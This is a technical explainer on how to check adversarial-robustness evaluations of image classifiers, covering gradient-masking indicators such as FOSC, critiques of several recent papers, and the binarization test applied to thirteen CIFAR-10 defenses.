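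For example, an attack with an epsilon of 0.03 might so far have changed three pixel values, with gradients of 2, −1 and 0.5, by 0.03, −0.03 and 0.01. The first term is 0.03 × 3.5 = 0.105 and the second is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.005 = 0.095, so the FOSC is 0.01. All of it comes from the third value, which can still rise by 0.02. If the attack had moved all three values to the wrong ends of their ranges, the FOSC would be 0.21, the highest possible for this gradient.

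FOSC can expose a failure that the incomplete optimization indicator misses. On a jagged loss, PGD may jump back and forth for hundreds of steps without raising its best loss. The indicator then detects no further progress, while a large FOSC shows that the gradient still points to large gains that the attack never makes. But a low FOSC does not show that the attack is strong, because FOSC is 0 at a true peak, wherever the gradient vanishes, and at smooth local peaks where the model still answers correctly.

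FOSC values are also hard to compare across models, since they grow with epsilon, the number of pixels and the scale of the loss. FOSC is most useful for following one network through training, or for comparing networks that differ only in their training settings.

### Masking that nobody designed

Li and colleagues used FOSC in this way in a paper for ICLR 2025, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that minimizes

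$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's output can shift when an attacker changes the image, and $\beta$ sets its weight. A short PGD run approximates the maximum. Training can lower this estimate either by making the network robust or by making its loss so jagged that the short run finds nothing harmful.

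Li and colleagues found that some TRADES networks had much higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack. Small batches, high learning rates and low values of $\beta$ made this gap more likely, as did training on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. The gap did not appear in every training run. High FOSC values accompanied it, and Li and colleagues concluded that gradient masking was the cause. They recommended adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC rises above a threshold.

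TRADES contains no component that blocks gradients, so inspecting its design would reveal nothing to repair with BPDA or EoT. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) describes the belief among TRADES users that its default settings are safe as an untested assumption. The evidence of gradient masking comes from two datasets of small images, and AutoAttack exposed it without being adapted to TRADES. The masking therefore does the most harm when researchers choose between training runs by PGD accuracy, which favours runs that mask their gradients.

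### Putting a number on gradient masking

Some of the five warning signs need expensive black-box attacks, and most give only a yes or a no. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, looked for cheap measures that also show how severe the masking is, and tested five on CIFAR-10 networks:

- Gradient norm is the average length of the loss gradient at the original images.
- FGSM–PGD similarity is the cosine of the angle between the perturbations that FGSM and a 10-step PGD produce. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
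- PGD collinearity is the average cosine between PGD's perturbations after consecutive steps.
- Linearization error is the relative difference between a logit's true value after a perturbation and the value that the gradient at the original image predicts.
- Robustness information compares the gradient at the original image with the gradient at the nearest adversarial example that DeepFool finds.

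If PGD ends with every pixel value at its limit, a similarity of 0.70 means that the two attacks move 15% of the values in opposite directions. At 0.07 the share is 46%, so the first gradient predicts PGD's final direction little better than chance.

Gomes tested 25 networks and judged that six masked their gradients, mainly because their accuracy was far higher under FGSM than under stronger attacks. In an extreme case, a network trained only on FGSM examples with an epsilon of 16/255 had 71% clean accuracy, 88.5% accuracy under the same FGSM attack, and 0% under PGD. The table gives the range of each measure, with the similarity and the linearization error measured at an epsilon of 8/255.

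| Measure | 16 defended networks without masking | 6 networks with masking | 3 undefended networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM–PGD similarity | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.07 to 0.48 | 0.06 to 0.29 |
| PGD collinearity | 0.43 to 0.68 | 0.06 to 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Linearization error | 0.09 to 1.11 | 2.0 to 11.3 | 3.9 to 5.4 |
| Gradient norm | 0.008 to 0.052 | 0.021 to 0.742 | 0.068 to 0.254 |
| Robustness information | 0.51 to 0.91 | 0.14 to 0.79 | 0.34 to 0.78 |

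The first three measures separate the two defended groups completely, while the other two overlap. Gomes recommends FGSM–PGD similarity and PGD collinearity.

But undefended networks score as badly as masked ones, even though PGD reduced the accuracy of all three undefended networks to 0%, which shows that their gradients were not masked. These measures detect a strongly curved loss, which can accompany masking but also occurs in ordinary networks. A low similarity is therefore suspicious only if the measured robust accuracy is high.

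The separation is also less useful than it looks, because four of the six masked networks already have little or no accuracy under PGD. Their accuracy is 0% to 11.5% under PGD and 0% to 1.5% under AutoAttack. The other two, the published defenses Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, keep 73.5% and 67.5% accuracy under PGD but only 39% each under AutoAttack. Evaluators most need a warning about these two, but their similarities of 0.45 and 0.48 are the closest of the six to those of the networks without masking, which start at 0.58. Two networks are too few to show where a threshold should lie.

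The evidence is also partly circular because Gomes used the gap between FGSM and stronger attacks both to label the networks and to score the measures, one of which directly compares FGSM with PGD. The paper is a single-author draft with unresolved notes in the text. Gomes warns that the measures depend on a network's architecture, so each architecture would need a reference value from a network already known to be robust.

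### What an attack's path reveals

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) casts doubt on such measures, though its evidence is thin. Durgule recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training, and two had adversarial training with an epsilon of 0.1 or 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale. The attack's loss followed similar paths on the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that the path of the loss does not reliably show how robust a network is.

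The comparison mixes two threat models. Durgule recorded the paths at an epsilon of 0.1, where the two networks had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%. The 60-point difference appears only at 0.2. Since the networks were about equally robust at 0.1, we would expect similar loss curves, and they do not count against the measure.

Durgule also found that, at the start of the attack, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Durgule concludes that strong robustness does not require well-aligned gradients. The low value could equally be a sign of gradient masking in the second network, in which case its reported robustness of 68.24% would be too high. Durgule evaluated robustness only with PGD, so the study cannot distinguish the two explanations, but running AutoAttack or a query-based attack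 on that network might.

Durgule prefers to count the attack steps until the model first gives a wrong answer, because this separates the networks most clearly. That measure is close to robust accuracy, since evaluators count an image as robust if the model never misclassifies it during the attack. If the attack is weak, both measures will be too high.

### Checking the gradient against the loss

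An evaluator can also test directly whether a gradient is correct. The finite-difference check compares the slope that the gradient predicts in some direction $v$ with the slope that the loss actually shows over a small distance $\eta$:

$$\Delta_v = \left| v^\top \nabla_x L(x) - \frac{L(x + \eta v) - L(x - \eta v)}{2\eta} \right| .$$

Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used this check in *DRIFT* to argue that their defense does not mask gradients. DRIFT places four small convolutional filters in front of a frozen classifier and picks one at random for each prediction. Training pushes the filters' gradients in different directions so that an attack on one transfers poorly to the others. Each filter adds its output to the original image, so the design is very similar to the randomized ensembles in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*.

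The check used ten random directions per ImageNet photograph on ViT-B/16, an image transformer. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008 for three values of $\eta$, and the median gradient length was 1.67. Guesmi and Shafique consider the mismatch small and the gradients informative.

The mismatch is small in absolute terms but larger than the slopes being checked. An ImageNet photograph at the usual input size has 150,528 pixel values, so a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given gradient. With a gradient of length 1.67, the typical slope along a random direction is about 0.003. In their plot of the loss around an image, the loss varies by 0.00004 to 0.00005 across the width, which implies a similar slope of about 0.002. A gradient of zero would therefore have produced a smaller mismatch. Testing along the gradient itself, where the predicted slope is 1.67, would have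 been much more informative.

The plot has a similar weakness. It extends 3/255 in each of two directions of length 1, so its corners lie about 0.017 from the image. An attacker who changes every pixel value by 4/255 moves the image about 6.1. The smooth surface in the plot covers less than 0.3% of that distance, so it shows little about the region that PGD searches.

Even a perfect match would not have shown that the robustness was real. Guesmi and Shafique used the same random filters on both sides of each comparison, which is the right way to test a derivative, but it removes the variation between filters that hinders an attacker. In their own results at an epsilon of 4/255, robust accuracy on ViT-B/16 was 57.62% when PGD averaged each gradient over 5 random draws, 44.39% with 10 and 38.57% with 20. The defense passed the check, yet increasing the draws from 5 to 20 lowered its robust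 accuracy by 19 points, and accuracy was still falling at 20 draws.

The attacker does not need random draws because there are only four filters to choose from. Averaging the gradients of all four gives the exact result with less computation than five draws. That attack would probably leave DRIFT with less than 38.57% robust accuracy.

The main results also emphasize a weaker attack, PGD with EoT and BPDA. DRIFT is fully differentiable, so attacking it doesn't require BPDA, and replacing the filters' derivative with the identity only makes the gradient less accurate. On ViT-B/16, accuracy was 56.74% under PGD with EoT and 64.17% when BPDA was added. An evaluator should report the lower figure. Guesmi and Shafique list both but quote the higher one in their discussion of adaptive attacks.

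### Auto-ART and the 92% figure

Auto-ART, an open-source framework by Abhijit Talluri, combines several such measures into a gate that screens a model before any compute-intensive attack runs. According to the abstract of the 2026 preprint, the gate "correctly identifies gradient masking in 92% of flagged configurations", which would mean that 92% of its alarms are right. In the appendix, however, the figure comes from 12 setups already known to mask gradients, of which the gate flagged 11. It is therefore the share of masked setups that the gate detects, and does not show how many alarms are false.

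Talluri also chose the threshold so that the gate would detect at least 92% of these same 12 setups. The result therefore shows how well the threshold fits them and does not predict performance on new models. The preprint does not list the setups. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, 12 cases would give an imprecise estimate, and Talluri's 95% interval runs from 64% to 100%.

The descriptions of the gate are inconsistent. One passage attributes the 92% to the FOSC threshold, but in the results FOSC alone detects 75%, and only the full gate reaches 92%. One description also says the gate combines FOSC, the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, and sensitivity to noise, while in the results a measure of how well the network separates its classes replaces the noise test.

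Talluri also uses the name FOSC for the average length of the loss gradient over the test images, which is essentially Gomes's gradient norm and not the measure Wang and colleagues defined. The gate raises an alarm when this average exceeds 0.1, so defensive distillation, whose gradients round to zero, would easily pass. The original FOSC is also 0 when the gradient vanishes, but it takes into account where the attack ended up.

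Talluri's threshold of 0.1 does not carry over to other measurements either. Gomes found a gradient norm of 0.011 for a network by Wong and colleagues, whereas Talluri reports 0.14 for a network from the same paper. Differences in how the two computed the gradient may explain this, but in that case the threshold is of little use outside Talluri's own code. In Gomes's data, no threshold on the gradient norm separates masked networks from the rest.

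The only information on false alarms comes from ten RobustBench models. The gate flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy, the Wong network and one by Sehwag and colleagues. Talluri says the two models' scores are consistent with unreliable gradients but reports no stronger attack that lowers their accuracy. Gomes found no sign of masking in the Wong network, which had an FGSM–PGD similarity of 0.69. Across the ten models, the gradient norm mostly falls as robust accuracy rises, so the gate may simply be flagging the less robust models.

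If both alarms were false, the false positive rate would be 2 in 10. Suppose an evaluator used a gate with that rate to screen 112 models, 12 of which mask their gradients, and the gate detected 11 of the 12. It would raise 11 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so only 35% of its alarms would be right. To support the claim in the abstract, Talluri would have to fix the thresholds in advance and then test the gate on new models. Many of these models would need robustness that had survived adaptive attacks or, for very small networks, had been computed exactly by a verifier.

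## Planting an adversarial example: the binarization test

Passive checks do not show whether the model has adversarial examples that the attack should have found. The binarization test removes that uncertainty by planting an adversarial example for every test image and running the same attack on the altered model.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed the test and compared a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. One error is enough to reject a proof, even if the theorem is true. But critics of a defense have usually had to break it, which takes far more work. A failed binarization test is like an error in the proof. The defense may still be robust, but its evaluation is not evidence that it is.

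Researchers had earlier planted adversarial examples in a network as traps, so that attackers would find them and give themselves away, but this "honeypot" defense failed. Zimmermann and colleagues plant adversarial examples to test the attack.

### Building the test for one image

Most image classifiers have two parts. The feature extractor, $f^*$, contains every layer except the last and turns an image into a list of numbers called features, often several hundred. The last layer, or readout, computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the features. The evaluator keeps the feature extractor and replaces the readout.

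For each test image $x_c$, the procedure is as follows:

1. The evaluator draws random images from inside the epsilon-ball, each no more than 95% of epsilon away from $x_c$. These are the inner points, and $x_c$ itself joins them.
2. The evaluator draws one or more random images exactly epsilon away from $x_c$. These are the boundary points, which will serve as the planted adversarial examples.
3. The feature extractor processes all these images, and the evaluator stores their features.
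4. The evaluator trains a new readout $g$ with only two classes: class 0 for the inner points and class 1 for the boundary points. The readout must classify every one of them correctly. If training cannot achieve this, the evaluator skips the image.
5. The evaluator rescales the new readout's weights so that its outputs cover about the same range as the original model's logits.
6. The evaluator joins the two parts into a new classifier, $h(x) = g(f^*(x))$, and runs the original attack on it with the original settings. The attack starts from $x_c$ and succeeds if it finds a point in the epsilon-ball that $h$ assigns to class 1.
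7. The evaluator draws random points from the same ball and records whether $h$ assigns any of them to class 1.

Each image gets its own readout. The test score is the share of images for which the attack succeeds, and the random attack success rate is the share for which random sampling succeeds. The test uses only whether the attack succeeds, so it applies equally to gradient-based, query-based and transfer attacks. In contrast, most of the six indicators of Pintor and colleagues need a gradient or a loss.

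The test is relevant to the original model because both models have the same feature extractor. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixel values, and let $w$ be the weights of the new readout. A gradient-based attack on the new classifier follows

$$\nabla_x h(x) = J(x)^\top w ,$$

while an attack that tries to push the original model from the true class $y$ to a wrong class $j$ follows $J(x)^\top (w_j - w_y)$. Only the weights differ. If some part of the feature extractor makes $J(x)$ zero or erratic, both attacks receive the same useless information.

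The rescaling in step 5 preserves this similarity. Very large logits can mask a model's gradients, as in defensive distillation. Suppose a network's logits range over thousands, and the new readout's outputs range from −5 to 5. A gradient-based attack could then work on the test model but fail on the original, so a broken attack would pass the test. Multiplying all the outputs by the same positive number restores the original range without changing any decision, so the planted example remains valid.

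The new classifier necessarily has only two classes, but AutoAttack's difference-of-logits loss needs at least three. An evaluator whose attack uses that loss must use a different one for the test, so the test examines a slightly different attack from the one used to estimate robustness.

### Why a solution must exist

The guarantee follows from step 4. The clean image is one of the inner points, so a readout that separates the two groups perfectly puts it in class 0 and the boundary point in class 1. The boundary point is exactly epsilon from the clean image, which the threat model allows, so it is an adversarial example for $h$. The evaluator can confirm this by running $h$ on both images.

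The boundary point must also be a valid image. Zimmermann and colleagues define boundary points only by their distance from the original, but the attack also has to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. If a pixel is already at 1 and the boundary point raises it further, the attack can never reach that point. The implementation therefore has to clip the boundary point to the valid range before training the readout.

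Perfect separation is possible if the features of the boundary point lie outside the smallest convex region that contains the features of all the inner points. With several hundred features, this is nearly always true. Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip images for only one of the thirteen defenses they tested, and they skipped only a few. That defense mixes each input with random other images, so the features change from run to run, and they attribute the skipped images to this randomness.

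Randomness also weakens the guarantee. If the model draws new random numbers for each prediction, $h$ may assign the planted point to class 1 on one run and to class 0 on the next. Evaluators of randomized defenses should check how often the planted point keeps its label.

The test also cannot work on an extractor that gives every image in the ball the same features. No readout could then separate boundary points from inner ones, and the evaluator would skip every image. Such a model would be robust, so many skipped images do not by themselves indicate a flawed attack.

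### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, $x$ and $y$. The clean image is at (0, 0) and epsilon is 1, so the attacker may use any point where both values are between −1 and 1. The features are the two pixel values. The planted point is the corner (1, 1), and the nearest inner point is (0.95, 0.95).

The readout computes $x + y$, which gives 2 for the planted point, 1.9 for the nearest inner point and 0 for the clean image. If the evaluator puts the decision boundary halfway between the two groups, at 1.95, every point with a larger sum belongs to class 1.

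These points form a small triangle in the corner of the square. Its two short sides are 0.05 long, so its area is 0.00125, and the square's area is 4. A random point therefore has about a 0.03% chance of landing in the triangle. With 200 random draws, the chance that at least one lands there is about 6%.

A gradient-based attack solves the task in one step. The gradient of $x + y$ is (1, 1) everywhere, so a step of size 1 in the direction of its sign goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Over many such images, the attack's test score would be 100% and the random attack success rate about 6%, which would show that the attack uses information that random sampling lacks.

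A small change to the model makes the same attack fail. Suppose the feature extractor first rounds each pixel value down to a multiple of 0.1. The planted point keeps the features (1, 1), and the nearest inner point now has the features (0.9, 0.9), so the readout can still separate them. But the derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the attack computes a gradient of zero, stays at (0, 0) and fails, even though the solution is still in the corner. If the attacker uses BPDA with the identity as the derivative of the rounding step, the gradient is (1, 1) again and one step solves the task. This repair raises the test score from 0% to 100%, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how robust the original model is.

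Coarser rounding would stop the test from working. If the extractor rounded each value to the nearest 0.25, (0.95, 0.95) and (1, 1) would both have the features (1, 1), so no readout could separate them and the evaluator would have to skip the image.

### What makes the test hard or easy

A test that random sampling can solve reveals little about an attack. The test's difficulty depends mainly on the fraction of the epsilon-ball that belongs to class 1, which the evaluator can change in several ways. The table shows the effect of these changes in the two-dimensional example without rounding. One sign-gradient step of size 1 solves every version.

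| Version of the example | Class 1 | Share of the square | Success of 200 random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | $x + y > 1.95$ | 0.03% | 6% |
| The only inner point is the clean image | $x + y > 1$ | 12.5% | almost 100% |
| The nearest inner point is (0.5, 0.5) | $x + y > 1.5$ | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| A second planted point at (1, −1) | $x > 0.975$ | 1.25% | 92% |
| One planted point, at (1, 0) instead of the corner | $x > 0.975$ | 1.25% | 92% |
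| Decision boundary 90% of the way to the planted point | $x + y > 1.99$ | 0.001% | 0.25% |

Adding inner points makes the test harder, because some of them lie closer to the planted point and the readout has to fit class 1 into a smaller region. Adding boundary points makes it easier, because the readout must include them all in class 1. Keeping the inner points further from the edge of the ball also makes the test easier, because class 1 can then extend further inwards.

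The evaluator can also choose where on the edge to plant the point. Zimmermann and colleagues used the corners of the ball, where every pixel value has changed by the full epsilon, because they found this made the test harder. In the two-dimensional example, a point in the middle of a side leaves a strip of the square in class 1, while a point at a corner leaves only a triangle.

The last way to change the difficulty is to move the decision boundary. After training, many different readouts classify all the sampled points correctly, and they differ in how close the boundary is to the planted point. The evaluator can shift it by changing one number in the readout, the bias. If $s_{in}$ is the highest score of any inner point and $s_{b}$ the score of the planted point, the boundary lies at

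$$t = s_{in} + \kappa\,(s_{b} - s_{in}) .$$

At $\kappa = 0.5$ the boundary is halfway between the inner point and the planted one, and as $\kappa$ approaches 1 only points that score almost as high as the planted one still count as solutions. Zimmermann and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.999. The definition in their appendix, as worded, would put the boundary next to the inner point instead. Their plot of the effect and their stated aim of making the test hard both support the version given here, but the definition is worth checking when reimplementing the test. In the two-dimensional example, a $\kappa$ of 0.999 would lower the chance of success for 200 random draws from 6% to less than one in a million, while the appendix's wording would raise it to about 22%.

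Zimmermann and colleagues showed the effect of $\kappa$ on a defense by Mustafa and colleagues, which constrains a network's hidden features. The PGD attack from the defense's own evaluation left 32.32% robust accuracy, APGD left 8.16%, and FAB left 0.71%. As the decision boundary moved closer to the planted point, the test scores of PGD and APGD fell, as did the random attack success rate, while FAB kept a perfect score. The test therefore identified the strongest attack only in its harder settings. This result covers a single defense, but it is a useful check because robust accuracy ranks the attacks independently of the test.

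Random sampling succeeds much less often in high dimensions than in two. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the features equal the inputs, a readout that adds up the changes in the planted direction would give the planted corner a score of 3,072, in units of epsilon. A random corner would score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 55. The halfway boundary would be more than 28 standard deviations away, so no realistic number of random draws would reach it, but one sign-gradient step still would.

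Random sampling sometimes succeeds on a real network, which means many points in the ball share the property the readout learned to recognize. That property is most likely the amount of noise. A corner changes every pixel value by the full epsilon, while a typical inner point changes pixel values by slightly less than half of epsilon on average. If the features encode how noisy an image is, the readout can separate the two groups by noise level alone, and then almost any corner counts as a solution. This would explain why Zimmermann and colleagues measured a much higher random attack success rate when they included corners in the random draws. An evaluator who samples only from the interior of the ball may miss that the test is too easy.

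### Tuning the difficulty

A test can also be too hard. The planted example may be more difficult to find than a natural adversarial example, since an attack on the original ten-class model can aim at any of nine wrong classes, while the test may leave only a tiny target around a single point. A strong attack could then fail, which would be a false alarm. If the test is too easy, a weak attack passes, which is a miss. Zimmermann and colleagues regard a miss as the more dangerous error, so they recommend starting with a hard test and relaxing it:

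1. The evaluator sets the test to be as hard as possible. An earlier workshop version by Zimmermann and colleagues adds that it must still be computationally feasible.
2. The evaluator runs the attack and lowers the difficulty until the test score is almost perfect.
3. If no setting gives an almost perfect score, the attack has failed the test.
4. Otherwise, the evaluator compares the test score with the random attack success rate at that setting. If the test score is not substantially higher, the attack performs poorly. If the gap is large, the attack passes.

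In their own experiments, they set the passing score at 0.95, so with 512 images an attack can fail on at most 25 and still pass.

The comparison in the last step is essential because the evaluator relaxes the test until the attack does well, and almost any attack does well on a test that is easy enough. The table gives invented scores for two attacks on the same defense.

| Position of the decision boundary ($\kappa$) | Attack A | Attack B | Random sampling |
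|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Attack A passes at the hardest setting, where random sampling almost never succeeds. Attack B passes only at the easiest setting, where it scores 0.96 but random sampling solves the task for 90% of the images. The 4% of images on which Attack B failed could all be among the 10% that random sampling did not solve, so Attack B may have failed on as many as 40% of those harder images. Reporting only the 0.96 score would therefore be misleading.

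Zimmermann and colleagues do not say how large a gap counts as "substantially higher", so two evaluators could draw different conclusions from the same numbers. For example, Attack B at a $\kappa$ of 0.5 is well ahead of random sampling but misses the pass mark, and relaxing the test to help it pass narrows the gap. The simplest safeguard is to publish the test score, the random attack success rate and the settings together. Evaluators who compare several attacks on one defense should also use the same settings for all of them, as in the experiment on the defense by Mustafa and colleagues.

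### Settings and cost

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, using 512 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images. They kept the original source code and attack settings, with as few changes as possible. All thirteen defenses used the $\ell_\infty$ threat model, twelve with an epsilon of 8/255 and one with 0.01.

| Setting | Usual value | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Inner points per image | 999, plus the clean image | 9,999 for one defense |
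| Boundary points per image | 1, at a corner of the ball | 10 for one defense |
| Largest distance of an inner point | 95% of epsilon | None |
| Position of the decision boundary ($\kappa$) | 0.999 | None |
| Random draws per image | 200 from the interior and 200 from the corners | None |

The main text and the appendix swap the symbols $\xi$ and $\eta$. In the main text, $\xi$ is the limit on the inner points, as a share of epsilon, and $\eta$ is the distance of the extra points outside the ball that are needed for defenses with a detector. The appendix instead uses $\eta = 0.05$ for the gap between the inner and boundary points and $\xi = 1.75$ for the distance of the outside points. Inner points therefore lie within 95% of epsilon, and outside points lie at 1.75 times epsilon.

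The main text recommends giving random sampling about as many attempts as the attack makes queries, such as 20 draws for a 20-step PGD attack. The experiments used 400 draws, 20 times as many, which makes the comparison harder for the attack and gives a more cautious estimate of how easy the test is.

Producing all the results took about 2,500 GPU hours on NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti cards, a consumer model from 2018. That averages about 190 hours per defense, or eight days on a single card. The total covers both the original evaluations and the stronger attacks that Zimmermann and colleagues compared with them, so testing a single attack would take less time.

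Building the test can take much of the computation, especially if the attack is short. With the usual settings, 512 images require about 512,000 passes through the feature extractor for the sampled points, plus about 205,000 for the random draws. A 20-step PGD attack on the same images computes only 10,240 gradients. If the attack uses 1,000 steps and several restarts, the test takes little more computation than the attack alone. Each image has its own readout, so standard attack code has to process the images one at a time unless the evaluator rewrites it to handle many readouts at once.

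### Defenses with a detector

An adversarial example against a defense with a detector must be misclassified and get past the detector. The basic test doesn't check the second condition, so Zimmermann and colleagues designed two variants, the regular test and the inverted test. For these experiments, they set each detector to reject 5% of clean images.

In the regular test, the detector must accept the planted point, so the evaluator draws random boundary points until the detector accepts one. The evaluator leaves the detector unchanged, because adjusting it might require a difficult optimization. The attack succeeds if it finds a point inside the ball that the new classifier puts in class 1 and the detector accepts.

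The regular test also needs extra reference points for feature-matching attacks. Such an attack changes an image until its internal features resemble those of an ordinary image from another class, which the detector would accept. The test has no such image, because class 1 exists only around the edge of this one ball. The evaluator therefore draws reference points at 1.75 times epsilon, keeps those that the detector accepts, and trains the readout to put them in class 1 too. The attack may match the features of these points but may not return them as solutions, because they lie outside the ball.

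An attack that ignores the detector can pass the regular test, because the designers tuned the detector for the original classification task and it may reject almost nothing on the new one. Many evaluations of detector defenses have used this kind of attack, so the evaluator needs a way to expose it.

The inverted test reverses the detector's decision. The planted point is one that the detector rejects, and the attack succeeds only if it finds a point that the classifier puts in class 1 and the detector rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account can search for accepted or rejected points, provided the evaluator also reverses the decision in the attack's code. An attack that ignores the detector returns the same kind of point in both tests, so it cannot pass both.

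Suppose such an attack always finds a point in class 1, and the detector rejects 2% of the points it finds. The attack scores 0.98 on the regular test and 0.02 on the inverted test. If the detector rejected 70% of the points, the scores would be 0.30 and 0.70. As long as the detector rejects the same share of points in both tests, an attack that ignores the detector cannot have scores that add up to more than 1, so at least one score is 0.5 or lower. The rejection rates may differ somewhat because the two tests use different planted points and therefore different readouts. But to score 0.95 on both tests, the attack would need the detector to reject at most 5% of its points in the regular test and at least 95% in the inverted test.

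An attack must therefore pass both variants, and Zimmermann and colleagues report the lower of the two scores. A high score on only one suggests that the attack targets the classifier and satisfies the detector's condition by accident.

The inverted test may be difficult to build for some detectors. Zimmermann and colleagues reason that any useful detector must reject some adversarial examples, which can then serve as planted points. But the evaluator finds planted points by random sampling, and a detector that recognizes optimized changes may seldom reject random ones. If it rejects one random corner in 1,000, the evaluator has to draw about 1,000 corners for each planted point. If it rejects none, the evaluator can't build the test this way.

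The pseudocode also contains a mistake. It defines the detector's output as 1 for a rejected image, but keeps only boundary points with an output of 1 in the regular test. An evaluator who copied it literally would plant points that the detector rejects and ask the attack to find points that the detector accepts, so a solution would no longer be guaranteed. The written description states the condition correctly.

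### Designs that the test does not fit

The basic test assumes that the model's last layer computes weighted sums of features, as it does in most image classifiers. The assumption held for eight of the thirteen defenses that Zimmermann and colleagues examined, and they tested those eight without a detector variant or any other change to the readout. For other designs, the evaluator has to build a two-class version of whatever mechanism makes the final decision.

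Adapting the test was straightforward for two defenses. One combines several readouts, so Zimmermann and colleagues replaced them with a set of two-class readouts. The other maps each image to a point in feature space and picks the class whose fixed prototype is nearest. For this defense, they assigned one existing prototype to the inner points and another to the boundary points, then retrained the linear layer that maps features to prototypes.

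They think the test could conceivably be adapted to k-nearest-neighbour classifiers too, but did not test this. These classifiers label an input by a vote among the $k$ closest stored examples. An evaluator could store the inner points as class 0 and the boundary point as class 1. With $k = 1$, the planted point is its own nearest neighbour and keeps its label. With $k = 5$, it would lose the vote by four to one and the guarantee would fail, unless the evaluator stored at least three copies of it. Since even a simple adaptation can remove the planted solution, the evaluator should check that the modified model misclassifies the planted point.

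The test is harder to adapt to some models. Some classifiers, for example, use a generative model for each class and choose the class whose model gives the image the highest probability. They have no separate readout to replace, so planting an adversarial example would mean altering the generative models themselves. Zimmermann and colleagues write that adapting the test to such designs may be impossible.

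The test also gives little information about a defense that works through its last layer, because the evaluator replaces that layer. Rescaling the outputs preserves the range of the original logits, but if the defense depends on some other property of the layer, such as an unusual way of combining the features, the new layer may remove the obstacle that made the original attack fail. The attack would then pass the test and still overstate the model's robustness.

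For these reasons, Zimmermann and colleagues do not present the binarization test as universal. They ask researchers who propose a defense with an unusual architecture, training method or decision rule to develop their own active test, suited to their claim. A defense's designers know which component is supposed to resist attacks, so they are well placed to keep it intact and plant a solution elsewhere. But they may also overlook the same weaknesses that their own attack misses, so it is better if someone else can rerun the test with a different attack.

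## What the binarization test found on thirteen defenses

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the binarization test on thirteen published defenses for CIFAR-10, three of which have a detector. For each defense, they tested an attack from the designers' own evaluation and a stronger attack that cut the measured robust accuracy by at least 12%. An attack needed a score of 0.95 to pass. If the defense had a detector, the attack needed that score on both the regular and the inverted test.

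| Defense | How it works | Original attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces colour values with rows of ones and zeros | Failed | Passed |
| k-winners-take-all | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | Failed | Passed |
| Teacher-guided training | Shapes the network's gradients to match those of a robust network | Failed | Passed |
| Error-correcting output codes | Combines several readouts | Failed | Passed |
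| Class prototypes | Picks the class with the nearest fixed point in feature space | Failed | Passed |
| Restricted hidden space (Mustafa and colleagues) | Constrains the network's hidden features | Failed | Failed |
| Mixup Inference | Mixes each input with random other images | Failed | Failed |
| Adversarial Interpolation | Changes how the network trains | Failed | Failed |
| Feature Scatter | Uses a variant of adversarial training | Passed | Passed |
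| EMPIR | Combines networks of different numerical precision | Passed | Passed |
| Statistical detector (Roth and colleagues) | Runs statistical tests on the classifier's confidence | Failed | Passed |
| Honeypot detector (Shan and colleagues) | Plants traps and looks for them in the activations | Failed | Failed |
| ML-LOO detector | Measures how the network's output depends on each pixel | Failed | Passed |

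All thirteen original evaluations overstated robustness. The test flagged eleven of them and missed two. Other researchers had already broken eleven of the thirteen defenses, including the two whose evaluations the test missed. Zimmermann and colleagues were the first to break the remaining two, teacher-guided training and ML-LOO.

The published abstract of Zimmermann and colleagues suggests that the stronger attacks passed the test on all eleven defenses whose original evaluations failed it, but the detailed results show this for only seven. On the other four, the stronger attack scored higher than the original but stayed below 0.95.

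On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the test could have prevented the publication of eleven flawed defenses. In the conclusion of their workshop version, they give the number as thirteen, although two of the flawed evaluations passed the test. Most of the evidence for this claim is hindsight, since they already knew that nine of the eleven evaluations were wrong. A failed test would also have stopped a paper only if the defense's designers or the paper's reviewers had acted on the result. The two unbroken defenses are stronger evidence because nobody knew in advance whether their evaluations were flawed.

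### A model that changed during the attack

Sarkar, Gali and colleagues (2021) proposed the teacher-guided defense in *Get Fooled for the Right Reason*. Adversarial training is slow because each training step requires a multi-step attack. To avoid this, they copied a property of robust networks, whose gradients tend to highlight the object in the picture. They trained a network so that the gradient of its score for the true class resembled that of an adversarially trained teacher. In a second phase, they also pushed the gradient of the loss towards the pixels most important to the teacher's output, narrowing these in stages to the top 50%. They reported that training took 10% to 20% as long as adversarial training.

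The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.63% on clean images and 54.71% under AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training had 87.25% and 44.04% in the same comparison.

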